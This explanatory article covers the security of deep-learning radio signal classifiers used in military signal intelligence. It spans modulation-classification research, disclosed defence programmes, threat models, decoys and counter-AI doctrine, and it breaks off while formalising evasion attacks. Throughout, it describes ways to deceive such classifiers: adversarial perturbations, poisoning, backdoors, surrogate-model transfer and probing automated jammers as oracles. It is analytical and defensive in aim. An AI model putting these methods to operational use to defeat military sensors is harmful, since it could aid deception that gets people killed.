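# Security of deep-learning signal intelligence systems in military and defence settings

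## What deep-learning signal intelligence does and where armed forces use it

Signal intelligence (SIGINT) is intelligence drawn from intercepted emissions. Communications intelligence (COMINT) is the branch that covers messages, speech and the patterns of their transmission, such as who transmits, how often and from where. Electronic intelligence (ELINT) covers radar and other signals that carry no message. Air-defence radars, ships' navigation radars and missile seekers differ in frequency and pulse timing, so an analyst can use these features to infer what kind of equipment is transmitting. Both branches support electronic warfare, which is military action to use the radio spectrum, deny it to an enemy or protect one's own use of it. Intelligence and electronic warfare often share receivers and data and differ mainly in how quickly they need results. An analyst may return to a recording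 for weeks, whereas the crew of an aircraft under missile threat needs an answer within seconds.

Over the past decade, researchers have brought deep neural networks into this work, followed by armed forces and manufacturers. A deep neural network is a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune on labelled examples instead of writing out rules. These networks have an unusual security problem because the enemy produces much of their input. An opponent may be able to mislead a network just by transmitting a signal, without breaking into any computer. How serious this is depends on which stages of the work use the networks and how well they perform when nobody is trying to fool them.

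### From antenna to report

Suppose a command vehicle sends a quarter-second burst of data at 300 megahertz (MHz), and a receiver on a hill some kilometres away picks it up along with everything else in the band. The receiver's own electronics add thermal noise. The receiver shifts a slice of spectrum around 300 MHz down to a low frequency, where a converter measures it at regular intervals, say a million times a second. Each measurement gives an I/Q sample, a pair of numbers that records the signal's amplitude and phase at that moment. The burst reaches the computer as 250,000 of these pairs, and every later step works on them or on something computed from them.

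Software must then check whether the samples contain a signal. The simplest detector measures the energy in each narrow channel and reports a signal when it exceeds the usual noise level by a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more distant transmitters but also produces more false alarms.

The next step is to classify the signal. For a communications signal, this means modulation classification, or working out which scheme the sender used to put data on the carrier wave. For radar, software first separates the overlapping pulse trains of different emitters and then assigns each train to a radar type. An operator who knows a communications signal's modulation can try to demodulate it and, if the sender did not encrypt it, recover speech or text, which a language model may then transcribe or translate.

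Transmitter identification recognises individual radios by small differences in their hardware, such as an oscillator that runs slightly fast or an amplifier that distorts a little more at full power. These imperfections leave traces in the samples, and a classifier trained on recordings of one radio can sometimes distinguish it from others of the same model. If that radio transmitted from a brigade headquarters yesterday and transmits from somewhere else today, the analyst has a clue to where the headquarters has moved.

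A single receiver usually gives only the direction a signal comes from. Analysts cross bearings from two receivers to find the transmitter's position, then compare that position with aerial images, earlier intercepts and reports from troops. This process, called fusion, leads to an intelligence report or a response, such as jamming or a warning to an aircrew. Some systems select the response automatically.

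A neural network may do any of the steps between the samples and the report. Each step depends on the one before, so errors accumulate. As an invented example, if a detector caught 95% of bursts, a modulation classifier labelled 90% of those correctly and a transmitter identifier got 85% of those right, the whole chain would name the right transmitter for about 73% of bursts (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85). Real errors are not independent, since a weak signal makes every step harder. Even so, most published research reports accuracy for only one step, which overstates the accuracy of the whole chain.

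### Decibels, I/Q samples and modulation

Engineers express power ratios in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which the value is 10 × log₁₀(P₁/P₂). Equal powers give 0 dB, a ratio of 2 gives about 3 dB, a ratio of 10 gives 10 dB and a ratio of 100 gives 20 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the signal with that of the noise. If the burst reaches the hill with a power of two picowatts and the noise in the same channel has a power of one picowatt, the signal-to-noise ratio is 3 dB. Ten times further away, in open space, the received power is a hundred times lower, so the ratio drops by 20 dB to −17 dB and the noise is fifty times as strong as the signal.

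Modulation is easiest to picture as points in a plane. Each I/Q sample is a point, with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical. The point's distance from the centre is the amplitude and its angle is the phase. In quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK), a common digital scheme, the sender holds the amplitude constant and picks one of four phases (45°, 135°, 225° or 315°). Each choice, called a symbol, carries two bits. With an amplitude of 1, the bits 00 might put the signal at (0.71, 0.71) and the bits 01 at (−0.71, 0.71). A related scheme, 8PSK, uses eight phases 45° apart and carries three bits per symbol.

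Noise moves each sample away from its constellation point, typically by 0.1 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, by 0.32 at 10 dB, and by 1, the amplitude of the signal, at 0 dB. Neighbouring points are 1.41 apart in QPSK but only 0.77 apart in 8PSK, so at 10 dB the four QPSK clusters stay distinct while the eight 8PSK clusters begin to overlap. At −6 dB the noise has four times the power of the signal, which makes a single sample almost useless, so a classifier has to combine information from many samples.

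The textbook model of a received signal is r(t) = c·s(t) + n(t), where s(t) is the sent signal, c is a constant that scales it, and n(t) is random noise. Real transmissions are distorted in other ways too, and *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016), an early and widely used paper on neural networks for radio, gives a fuller model that includes them. The oscillators of the sender and receiver drift apart, which rotates the whole pattern of points. Their clocks also drift, so the samples fall at shifting places within each symbol. Reflections from buildings and vehicles arrive as delayed copies and smear one symbol into the next. O'Shea and colleagues argue that an engineer who derives a classification rule by hand often has to simplify these effects away.

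### Threat libraries and their limits

For decades, military receivers have identified radars by looking them up in a stored library. A radar warning receiver measures the carrier frequency, width, direction and arrival time of each pulse, calculates the interval between pulses, and compares the results with its threat library. A hypothetical entry for a particular missile-guidance radar might list a carrier frequency of 9.3 to 9.5 gigahertz, a pulse width of 0.8 to 1.2 microseconds and an interval of 900 to 1,100 microseconds. The receiver assigns that radar's label to any pulse train that falls inside all three ranges. The method is fast, and an engineer can see why a label appeared and correct a bad entry without changing the others.

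A receiver cannot identify a new radar until someone has recorded its signal, analysed it, written a library entry and distributed that entry to the fleet. Many modern radars generate their waveforms in software, so their operators can change frequency from one pulse to the next, vary the interval between pulses, or reserve some modes for wartime. Signals that vary in this way move outside the ranges listed in the library. Widening the ranges is a poor remedy, because entries then overlap and one pulse train matches several radars. Small drones are also hard to keep up with in the library, because there are many models and a manufacturer or hobbyist can alter a radio link with a software update.

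These difficulties pushed forces towards learned classifiers, but the library is still in use. *Mission Data Support in the AI Age* (2025), a white paper from MASS, a British company that supports electronic warfare data, discusses "legacy" support under the heading "Here and now" and assigns artificial intelligence to the next generation of equipment. The heading suggests that MASS still saw the library as current practice when it revised the paper in May 2025, but it is weak evidence about any particular force, because MASS sells such support and first issued the paper in 2018.

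### Classifiers that learn from samples

O'Shea and colleagues wrote with spectrum sharing in mind, in which civilian radios look for gaps between other users, rather than for intelligence services. They objected that systems built by experts for one task were inflexible and took a great deal of effort to develop, while the variety of emitters and environments kept growing. A library engineer would have recognised these problems. Image and speech recognition had recently moved from hand-made features to learned ones, and the three researchers tried the same with radio.

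They generated their data with GNU Radio, a free software toolkit. They modulated real voice and text using eleven schemes, eight digital and three analogue, then added simulated drift, reflections and noise, with signal-to-noise ratios spread evenly from −20 to +20 dB. The researchers cut the signals into windows of 128 I/Q samples, each starting 64 samples after the last. At a million samples a second, each window lasts 128 microseconds and holds between 8 and 16 symbols. They used about 96,000 windows for training and about 64,000 for testing and validation.

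Their best network, CNN2, takes one window as a grid of 2 by 128 numbers. It is a convolutional network, so it slides small filters along the input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The first layer has 256 filters and the second has 80. A layer of 256 units then combines their responses, and a final layer produces a score for each of the eleven modulations, with the scores adding up to 1. During training, the software computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the correct modulation. A score of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The software then changes each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

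This process produces short patterns in the samples that tend to go with one modulation or another. The researchers compared them to matched filters, the templates that radio engineers design by hand to pull a known symbol out of noise. They hoped that the network would form many such templates without anyone specifying the waveform. Little radio knowledge went into the design. *Wireless Interference Identification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which adapted the design a year later, traces its structure to networks for images such as the MNIST set of handwritten digits, and notes that the network received no information on how I and Q samples belong together.

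For comparison, O'Shea and colleagues computed 32 expert features per window, which were statistics of the signal's amplitude, phase and powers at two time lags, and gave them to several conventional classifiers and a plain neural network. Above about +5 dB, the expert features did as well as CNN2. With weaker signals, CNN2 matched their accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio 2.5 to 5 dB lower. The researchers say this could at least double the area that a sensor covers, which is roughly right for open space. Received power there falls with the square of distance, so the covered area grows in proportion to the reduction in power that the receiver can tolerate. A 3 dB reduction doubles the area, 5 dB triples it, and 2.5 dB slightly less than doubles it. Over hills or through buildings, power falls faster and the gain is smaller. Better accuracy on weak signals is the most useful advantage for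 an intelligence service, because it can rarely place a receiver near the transmitter.

The headline accuracy deserves less trust because it is hard to reconcile with the paper's results at low signal-to-noise ratios. The paper reports 87.4% across all ratios, but around 50%, give or take 20 points, for all the compared classifiers at −6 dB. If the windows are spread evenly from −20 to +20 dB, about a third of them are below −6 dB. Even if CNN2 had scored 70%, the top of that range, on all of these, including those in which the noise is a hundred times as strong as the signal, it would have needed about 97% on the rest to reach 87.4% overall. Neighbouring windows also share half their samples, so unless the split between training and test data kept neighbours together, the network was trained on parts of the test set.

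Even with strong signals, CNN2 mistook some 8PSK for QPSK and some wideband FM for a form of AM. The researchers attribute the FM errors to pauses in the recorded speech, when only a bare carrier remains and the window contains nothing to distinguish the two schemes. They note that 8PSK's eight phases include QPSK's four, so certain data make the two look the same. With random data, however, eight symbols in a row all land on one set of four phases in fewer than one in a hundred windows, so drift and reflections probably contributed more to the 8PSK errors.

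All of this work was done in simulation. The researchers justify this by arguing that radio signals, unlike photographs, are synthetic to begin with, and that engineers understand the channel well enough to model it. The argument holds to some extent for common modulations, but it is much weaker for transmitter identification, where the system must learn the accidental flaws of one piece of hardware, and for enemy radars that nobody has recorded.

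A fixed list of labels also limits how well a classifier can handle unfamiliar signals. The eleven scores always add up to 1, so the classifier labels a twelfth modulation as one of the eleven, sometimes with a high score. Training can make a classifier tolerant of new variations on a known signal, but to report that a signal is new, a system needs an additional mechanism, such as a test of how far the input lies from anything in the training data.

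The researchers published their data, and their work led to the RadioML datasets, which became the field's common benchmark. Most later studies use RadioML 2016.10A, which has 220,000 windows of 128 samples in the same eleven modulations. RadioML 2018.01A has 24 modulations and windows of 1,024 samples. CNN2 became known as VT-CNN2, after Virginia Tech, where two of its three designers worked. Much of the published research on attacks against radio classifiers targets this small network and the 2016 data.

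Military funding soon followed. In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, announced its Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme. The programme aimed to develop neural networks that learn features from raw radio data and that direct a receiver to the important signals in a crowded band. A leading application of the learned features was recognising individual transmitters. The programme also covered receivers that tune themselves to the task and transmitters that synthesise new waveforms, for instance to make a friendly radio easier to recognise.

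### Known use and trials in 2025 and 2026

British officials have disclosed a little about the state of this work. The Royal Air Force (RAF) flies the RC-135W Rivet Joint, an aircraft that collects electronic intelligence with support from teams on the ground. Sensors on the RAF's aircraft produce more data each year than people can readily examine, and Osborne writes in *Debrief*, an Aviation Week report, that the RAF is experimenting with data science to sift it.

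The RAF's Project DEEP THOUGHT is the programme with the closest public link to signal intelligence. UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*, which relays a UK Defence Journal account, reports that the project applies artificial intelligence to electronic warfare data to support operational decisions. Electronic warfare here means detecting, analysing and exploiting enemy radio and radar emissions. The headline says the RAF uses the technology, but the article quotes Luke Pollard, then minister for defence readiness and industry, as telling the opposition defence spokesman Stuart Anderson that the ministry is "developing and testing" decision-support tools for commanders. Drone Wars UK's *UK military AI programmes* (2026), a campaign group's list, records that the ministry, after first refusing, named Deep Thought as an Air Command programme in a freedom-of-information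 response, and that little else is known. Neither account establishes whether the project classifies raw I/Q samples with neural networks or works on reports that older equipment has already produced, which makes its exposure to deceptive signals hard to judge.

In the *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (June 2026), the head of the British armed forces announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force with four priorities. Two of them are the fusion of intelligence by machine and a "recognised electromagnetic environment picture", a shared and current account of who is transmitting what and where, which the task force is still building. He also mentioned Project Recap, in which the RAF gathers data from its combat aircraft in one store and searches it for anomalies with models borrowed from other sectors, including financial technology. He said artificial intelligence had cut identification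 and response times in specialist intelligence work from weeks to hours, but he gave no error rates and did not say which kinds of data were involved. He also said that current uses "remain small scale and to some extent experimental", which is probably a fair description, given that he was urging faster adoption.

Manufacturers make bolder claims. Bittium, a Finnish maker of tactical radios, has worked with the software firm MarshallAI on turning radios that troops already carry into sensors that monitor the spectrum in real time. Dedicated electronic warfare equipment is often heavy, uses a lot of power and needs specialist operators, so an army has far fewer sets of it than ordinary radios. Shephard Media's *Bittium deploys AI to turn combat radios into EW sensors* reports that the company presents its radios as an addition to that equipment, not a replacement. The word "deploys" in the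 headline refers to a product and does not establish that any army relies on it.

Companies talk more freely about counter-drone receivers than about other parts of the market. On 28 July 2026 the Australian company DroneShield announced RfAI-3, the third generation of its software for recognising drones by their radio emissions, in a stock exchange notice titled *Material Contracts, Product Release & Trading Update* (2026). Most counter-drone receivers need a drone's signal in their catalogue before they can identify it reliably. GPS World's *DroneShield unveils RF intelligence engine* reports the company's claim that RfAI-3 reverses this order, detecting every emission in the band before looking for a match. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Droneshield releases third generation RfAI focusing on wideband detection*, the operator sees a full classification if an emission resembles a known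 drone signature. Otherwise, the software creates a signature for the unknown emission and shows it with an estimate of confidence.

This is one answer to the problem of the fixed list of labels, but it still relies on a library that people have to fill. The system uses the library midway through the process instead of at the start. According to *DroneShield unveils RfAI-3 intelligence engine*, company text published by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, DroneShield's engineers identify emitters and send new signatures to the whole deployed fleet, so an installation should perform better six months after delivery than on its first day. RfAI-3 is meant for the company's next generation of hardware, with first releases expected in the second half of 2026 and more through 2027. The same stock exchange notice reports contracts worth $23.2 million for a European military customer, but this doesn't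 prove that soldiers are using RfAI-3.

Almost nothing is public about how well any of these systems performs in the field. No independent measurement has come to light of how often DEEP THOUGHT, Bittium's radios or RfAI-3 miss a transmitter, how often they raise a false alarm in an hour of ordinary traffic, or how both figures change once an enemy alters its signals. The vendors' descriptions are sales material, and the official ones state purposes but not results. The main evidence on accuracy therefore comes from academic experiments, most of them on data like RadioML, and nobody outside the programmes can check how closely those data resemble the signals a fielded receiver picks up. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Warfare* (2026) records Pollard's reply to a February 2026 question about a different project, on cyber defence. He said the British ministry does not routinely comment on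 the development, deployment or performance of artificial intelligence projects, because details of their maturity could harm national security.

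## Who would attack these systems, and where they can reach them

An enemy already produces many of the signals these systems receive, so it could use the details that the British ministry withholds. The crew of the command vehicle in the earlier example choose their burst's power, timing, frequency and modulation. Unlike most people who upload holiday photographs, they care how software labels what they send, because artillery fire may follow if the listener on the hill labels the burst correctly.

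In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) treat the sender as the adversary and the eavesdropper as the target. They note that the same research could help an eavesdropper resist deception or help a sender hide, and they take neither side. An attacker in this field is anyone who tries to mislead the classifier, including soldiers who disguise their signals to protect themselves.

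When the crew disguise a burst, their own headquarters must still be able to decode it, so Flowers and colleagues judge an attack mainly by the bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong. This restriction has no close parallel in attacks on photographs, where the attacker fooling a classifier only needs people to notice nothing odd.

### What attackers want and where they can get in

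The crew's simplest aim is to go unnoticed. They can lower their power until the burst falls below the detector's threshold, point a directional antenna at their headquarters, or send nothing. If they have to transmit within range of the listener, they may want the classifier to mistake the burst for something else, such as a civilian data link. Causing any wrong label is easier than causing a specific one, and Flowers and colleagues add that the difficulty of causing a specific one depends heavily on the two modulations involved. Sometimes a low score for the correct label is enough, because an analyst may set an uncertain contact aside.

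Impersonation is more demanding because the attacker needs good recordings of the target radio, or the radio itself. If analysts track a brigade headquarters by the imperfections in one radio's signal, a second transmitter that reproduces them could make the headquarters appear to be somewhere else. Flooding takes much less skill, since many cheap emitters can fill a band with plausible contacts until analysts or computers fall behind.

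An attacker may also target the model itself. Armies can retrain their classifiers on the signals their receivers record, so an enemy can transmit misleading signals in the hope of corrupting a later version. Altering training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly is called poisoning. A related attack plants a backdoor, a fault that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears in the input. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) proposes such an attack for radio. Stealing or copying a model mainly helps an attacker rehearse other attacks in private.

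| Aim | Access points | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go unnoticed | Airwaves | Roughly which bands the enemy watches and how sensitive its receivers are | Its own power, timing and antenna direction |
| Be taken for something else | Airwaves | Which signals the enemy ignores; for a subtle disguise, the model or a good imitation of it | Its own waveform, without losing the message |
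| Impersonate another emitter | Airwaves, captured equipment | The emitter's signal, hardware flaws and habits | A precise transmitter, or the captured radio itself |
| Flood analysts | Airwaves, network | What raises an alert and how many alerts the enemy can handle | Many emitters, or a way to insert false reports |
| Corrupt later training | Field recordings, labelling, suppliers, model updates | Which data the enemy keeps, who labels them and when it retrains | Signals that the enemy will record, or the ability to change data, labels or updates |
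| Steal or copy the model | Captured equipment, suppliers, network | Where the model is stored and how its owner protects it | A working device, a copy of the files, or many observations of the model's responses |

An attacker who has no spy, no hacker and no captured equipment can reach these systems only by radio, which offers limited control. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) point out in their review, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, that a wireless attacker cannot directly edit the classifier's inputs or training data, or send it queries and read the answers. Attacks on online image services often rely on such queries.

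The other routes require the attacker to break in, recruit someone or seize something. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, an enemy could spy on a model's learned weights, poison its training sets, blind or deceive its sensors, disable its data relays or physically damage its hardware. Shared software makes some of these routes more valuable to an attacker. Where a maker updates a whole fleet at once, as DroneShield does, capturing one receiver could reveal the software on all the others, and a corrupted update could reach the whole fleet.

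### Getting the right waveform to the receiver

An attacker who knows which waveform would fool a classifier still has to get it into the classifier. In most research, the attacker adds a perturbation, a small waveform that changes the classifier's output, and Flowers and colleagues sort attacks by where it enters. With direct access, the attacker adds it inside the eavesdropper's computer, after the radio has received the signal. This is useful for finding a classifier's worst-case weakness, but the researchers consider it less realistic because the attacker would already have broken into the equipment.

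In a self-protect attack, the sender adds the perturbation to its own transmission. In a cover attack, a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, so one well-powered vehicle could shield several small radios. Cover is harder because the two signals have to combine correctly at the listener's antenna. At 300 MHz, the wavelength is one metre, so if the covering vehicle moves half a metre further from the listener, its waves arrive half a cycle later and push the samples in the opposite direction from the one intended. The perturbation also has to work at any time shift, because the start times of the listener's sample windows are unknown. A self-protecting sender avoids most of this problem because the signal and perturbation travel together, although noise and oscillator drift still alter what the classifier receives.

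Ordinary radio hardware also makes the attack harder. The listener's filters remove frequencies outside the channel, the attacker's amplifier can distort the perturbation, and the listener's converter rounds off fine detail. An attacker who knew the listener's position could aim the perturbation there and spare the friendly receiver. But intelligence receivers transmit nothing while they listen, so they are hard to find.

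### White-box, grey-box and black-box knowledge

A white-box attacker knows the target model completely, including its learned parameters. For radio, Adesina and colleagues also require the attacker to know the channel between their transmitter and the receiver. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, perhaps the network's design without its learned parameters, or typical channel conditions without the exact ones. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals.

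Researchers define "black-box" differently. Flowers and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the full training data but neither the network's design nor its learned parameters. Adesina and colleagues reserve it for an attacker who has neither the data nor the model. The difference matters for a military system because its owner may guard its recordings as closely as its software. If the attacker and target both train on the public RadioML files, a successful attack that is black-box under the first definition is closer to grey-box under the second. A real enemy would probably not have the target's training data.

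An attacker without access to the target model can collect signals of the kind the target handles, train a surrogate network on them and design a perturbation that fools the surrogate. The attacker then relies on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also fools the target. Transfer is possible because networks that learn the same task from similar data often depend on similar patterns. However, the attacker's recordings pass through a different channel from the target's, which weakens the surrogate. Adesina and colleagues also cite work in which attacks designed for a model that takes time samples did not necessarily transfer to one that takes frequencies, so an attacker may need to know how the target prepares its input.

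Evidence on attack transfer in radio is limited. According to *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), most earlier attacks assumed perfect knowledge of the target's design, and few studies explored transfer. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) tests only white-box attacks, on the grounds that they are more effective than the alternatives. That is a sensible choice for a designer who wants to test a defence against a severe attack, but a poor basis for estimating how often a real enemy would succeed.

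Military attackers have an advantage that academic experiments rarely include. The command vehicle's army can record its own radios at every range and in every mode, whereas the listening side has only the signals it managed to intercept. The attacker could use these recordings to train an excellent surrogate model. The surrogate might even be too accurate for attacks built on it to transfer well, because a transferable attack has to exploit the target's mistakes, and some of those come from the target's poorer data.

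Attackers can also learn about a classifier from how its operator reacts. Flowers and colleagues allow for an "oracle" that labels a limited number of inputs for the attacker, and they list observable radio transmissions as one possible source. A jammer that responds automatically could serve as an oracle, because if it jams one version of a burst and ignores another, the sender has learned something about the classifier. An attacker would learn much less from a classifier that only feeds reports to analysts.

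This kind of probing already works on people. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk in Ukraine describes a fake radio call he made in January 2025. His unit did not know who held a trench, so he pretended to be inside it and called for help, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed soldiers leaving a bunker to check, so the Ukrainians learned that the Russians held the trench.

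### Decoys, radio silence and reserve modes

Armies deceived radio listeners long before deep learning. An old Pentagon dictionary, quoted in Boing Boing's *This DOD glossary of milspec jargon is a writer's dream. Nightmare?* (2003), divides electromagnetic deception into three types. Manipulative deception hides or alters the telltale features of one's own emissions, simulative deception portrays friendly forces that may not exist, and imitative deception copies the enemy's signals. *JP 3-13.1*, a US doctrine publication on electronic warfare, later removed the three terms from the dictionary, but armies still use all three methods.

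Equipment that simulates signals is available on both the military and commercial markets. Popular Science's *Ukraine could use 'threat emitters' to trick Russian pilots* describes the Joint Threat Emitter, US training equipment that imitates air-defence radars and had reportedly reached Ukraine. One command unit controls up to 12 emitters, each of which simulates up to six threats, for a total of up to 72. TechRadar's *Mockingbird system uses fake RF emissions to bait enemy sensors* reports that Mockingbird, a decoy from Clarum Electronic Systems, records real emissions between 30 MHz and 40 GHz and plays them back.

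These decoys work without exploiting a weakness in neural networks. A classifier that labels a faithful copy of a radar's signal as that radar has identified the waveform correctly. The mistake is concluding that a radar is present, and an analyst with a threat library would make the same mistake. A learned transmitter identifier might even help the defender by detecting differences between the decoy's hardware and the original's.

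Sensor fusion also helps expose decoys, since a false ship that appears to one sensor but not to its neighbours looks suspicious. The US Navy's NEMESIS programme tries to defeat this check by showing the same false fleet to many scattered sensors at once. The Drive's *The Navy's Secretive And Revolutionary Program To Project False Fleets* reconstructs the programme from budget documents, which describe its purpose in more detail than its results.

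An adversary can deny these systems any input by keeping radio silence. Some operators now control drones through an optical fibre instead of a radio link, and because the fibre link emits no radio signal, a better classifier would not help to detect it. According to UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia was testing a new fibre-optic strike drone designed to be invisible to Ukrainian radio reconnaissance.

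Wartime reserve modes are waveforms or settings that a force keeps off the air in peacetime so that nobody can record them. They are therefore missing from both threat libraries and training sets. A receiver that uses a threat library reports such a signal as unknown if the library's entries are narrow enough, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels assigns it one of those labels.

Deep learning lets an enemy disguise signals in another way. A traditional decoy has to resemble what it imitates closely enough to fool a trained operator, but a perturbation only has to change the signal enough for the model to misclassify it, and the sender's own headquarters may still be able to read the message. The enemy can also corrupt the training process or steal the model. When many receivers run the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Fixing a faulty classifier, unlike fixing a faulty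 library entry, may require new recordings, labels and tests.

The purposes of deception have changed less than its methods. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) summarises a US Army manual that distinguishes deception meant to increase an enemy's uncertainty from deception meant to reduce it by making the enemy confident in a false belief. Flooding and low classifier scores increase uncertainty, while successful impersonation produces false confidence.

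An army can gain considerably from deceiving its enemy. War on the Rocks' *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2025) cites Barton Whaley's study of 124 battles between 1914 and 1969. The casualty ratio was 1:1.1 when attackers had neither deception nor surprise, 1:1.3 with deception alone, 1:2.0 with surprise alone and 1:6.3 with both. These are correlations, and commanders who organised a good deception may also have planned everything else better. Still, the figures help explain why an army would spend money on misleading a human or automated listener.

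### What armed forces say about counter-AI

Chinese military writers have been unusually open about attacking an enemy's models. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include junk inputs, corrupted training examples and emitters that mimic another vehicle's profile. Attacks on algorithms use specially made inputs. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to electromagnetic noise that ties up processors. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists backdoors and adversarial attacks among the methods.

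Defense One also describes an exercise at Zhurihe in which the defending side set out decoy guns and false unit signatures. The attackers, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at these decoys and revealed their own positions, and exercise control ruled that more than half of the attackers' artillery was already lost. The exercise is a good demonstration of decoys, but the account does not separate the software's errors from those of the officers using it, or specify how much of the deception was in the radio spectrum.

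The US Navy has offered to fund small firms to find ways to exploit weaknesses in neural-network sensors for electronic warfare and radar. The call for proposals, Navy SBIR's *Defeating Cognitive Sensors*, also requires firms to consider how the Navy could protect its own systems against the same methods.

A more recent solicitation concerns traffic analysis, the part of COMINT that studies patterns of transmission instead of content. Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a decoy phone that carries at least two AI-generated "personas" and imitates people's daily routines. The device should weigh under two pounds and run for up to 36 hours. It should at least defeat basic traffic analysis, and eventually behavioural tracking by advanced AI. The solicitation notes that a watcher can learn from inactivity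 as well as activity, so a unit that switches its phones off may still give information away.

Military Times compares the idea with the Japanese radio decoys of 1941, which persuaded US analysts that a fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor was still at home. In *Military Decoys for the Digital Age*, Tschimben, Bates and colleagues (2024) tried a modern form on a university campus. They learned recurring patterns from Wi-Fi records and used three decoy devices to reproduce the activity of a military scenario at three locations. The trial shows that such patterns can drive real devices, but not whether they would mislead a trained classifier.

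Other officials and commentators describe the contest in general terms. Grossman (2026), writing for the US National Defense University's press, argues that armed forces should seek "analytic superiority", which includes degrading an enemy's ability to build and use models. In *Battle Looming Between AI and Counter-AI, Says Official*, Vergun reports that Jude Sunderbruch, director of the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, spoke of a coming battle between AI and counter-AI. Such statements, like the calls for proposals, are good evidence that armed forces want these capabilities, but they don't establish that any of them has a working one.

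### The public record of attacks

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy using an adversarial perturbation, poisoned data or a backdoor against a military signal intelligence system in service. A former leader of the CIA's digital work writes in The Cipher Brief that attacks on machine learning "are not theoretical", but the article names no military incident, and its drone and intelligence examples are hypothetical.

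The closest public cases involve cameras. In 2023 Russia began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as official confirmation of the purpose. Moore said that tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. She did not say that any weapon had missed because of them. She was mainly concerned about speed, because if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

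In 2026 Russian trucks appeared with black and white stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images in the classifier's training set, but that any one pattern would work only briefly. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* cites Ukrainian analysts who think such paint makes almost no sense against machine vision. Neither side has published a measurement of the paint's effect. Brave1, the Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not discuss specifics.

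Reports on imitating radio signals leave the same question open. Clarum says that Mockingbird imitated one type of radar and several types of drone in combat tests, but Geekweek's *Ukraińscy weterani mają sposób na Rosję. Mockingbird i elektroniczne "duchy"* notes that the company did not say how Russian reconnaissance systems reacted. The Pokrovsk veteran now runs a decoy company and has a commercial reason to claim success against machines, but in War on the Rocks he calls the effect on automated classifiers his proposal, "not an observed result". He also points out that outsiders cannot observe what those classifiers decide.

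Secrecy makes the lack of confirmed cases weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A successful attacker would keep quiet, because publicity would prompt the other side to retrain its system. The target would also keep quiet, because an admission would tell the attacker which method worked and invite others to copy it. In many cases the target would not know it had been attacked. A classifier that mislabels a disguised burst produces the same kind of record as one that mislabels a weak burst, and nobody investigates a transmission that the system never flagged.

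If a real attack of this kind would be unlikely to become public, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has taken place. To use invented figures, someone who starts with a 50% estimate that an attack has happened, and gives a real attack a 5% chance of becoming public, should lower that estimate only to about 49%. The lack of public cases isn't evidence of hidden attacks either. Few armed forces have said that they rely on these classifiers, and an enemy may get all the protection it needs from a cheap decoy or by switching off its radio.

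## How a small change to a radio signal misleads a classifier

A command vehicle has to transmit to send orders, and a nearby decoy does not hide the vehicle's own signal. The crew could change that signal slightly so that their headquarters can still read it but a listener's classifier mislabels it. This is an evasion attack, which means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model misclassifies it. Researchers have mostly studied these attacks on modulation classification, partly because they can download suitable data.

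Experiments differ in how the perturbation reaches the classifier. In a digital test, researchers alter the numbers in a file and feed it straight to the network. A simulated-channel test adds computed noise, drift or fading before the signal reaches the network. In an over-the-air test, one radio transmits the altered signal and another receives it. A successful digital test proves that a harmful waveform exists, but proving that a transmitter can deliver it requires an over-the-air test.

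### Raising the classifier's loss

CNN2, the network that most of the studies below attack, takes its 128 I/Q samples as 256 numbers. During training, software changes the network's parameters to lower the loss, which is the penalty described earlier. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise the loss. Let x be the original 256 numbers, δ the perturbation, y the correct label, θ the parameters, f the network's output and L the loss. The attacker's problem is then:

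maximise L(f(θ, x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ P

The term ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squares of the 256 added numbers, and P is the limit on that sum. Without a limit, an attacker could drown the signal in noise. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, searched for the weakest perturbation that changes the label, instead of fixing P in advance. They measured its strength by power, which the transmitter must supply. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker replaces y with that label and lowers the loss.

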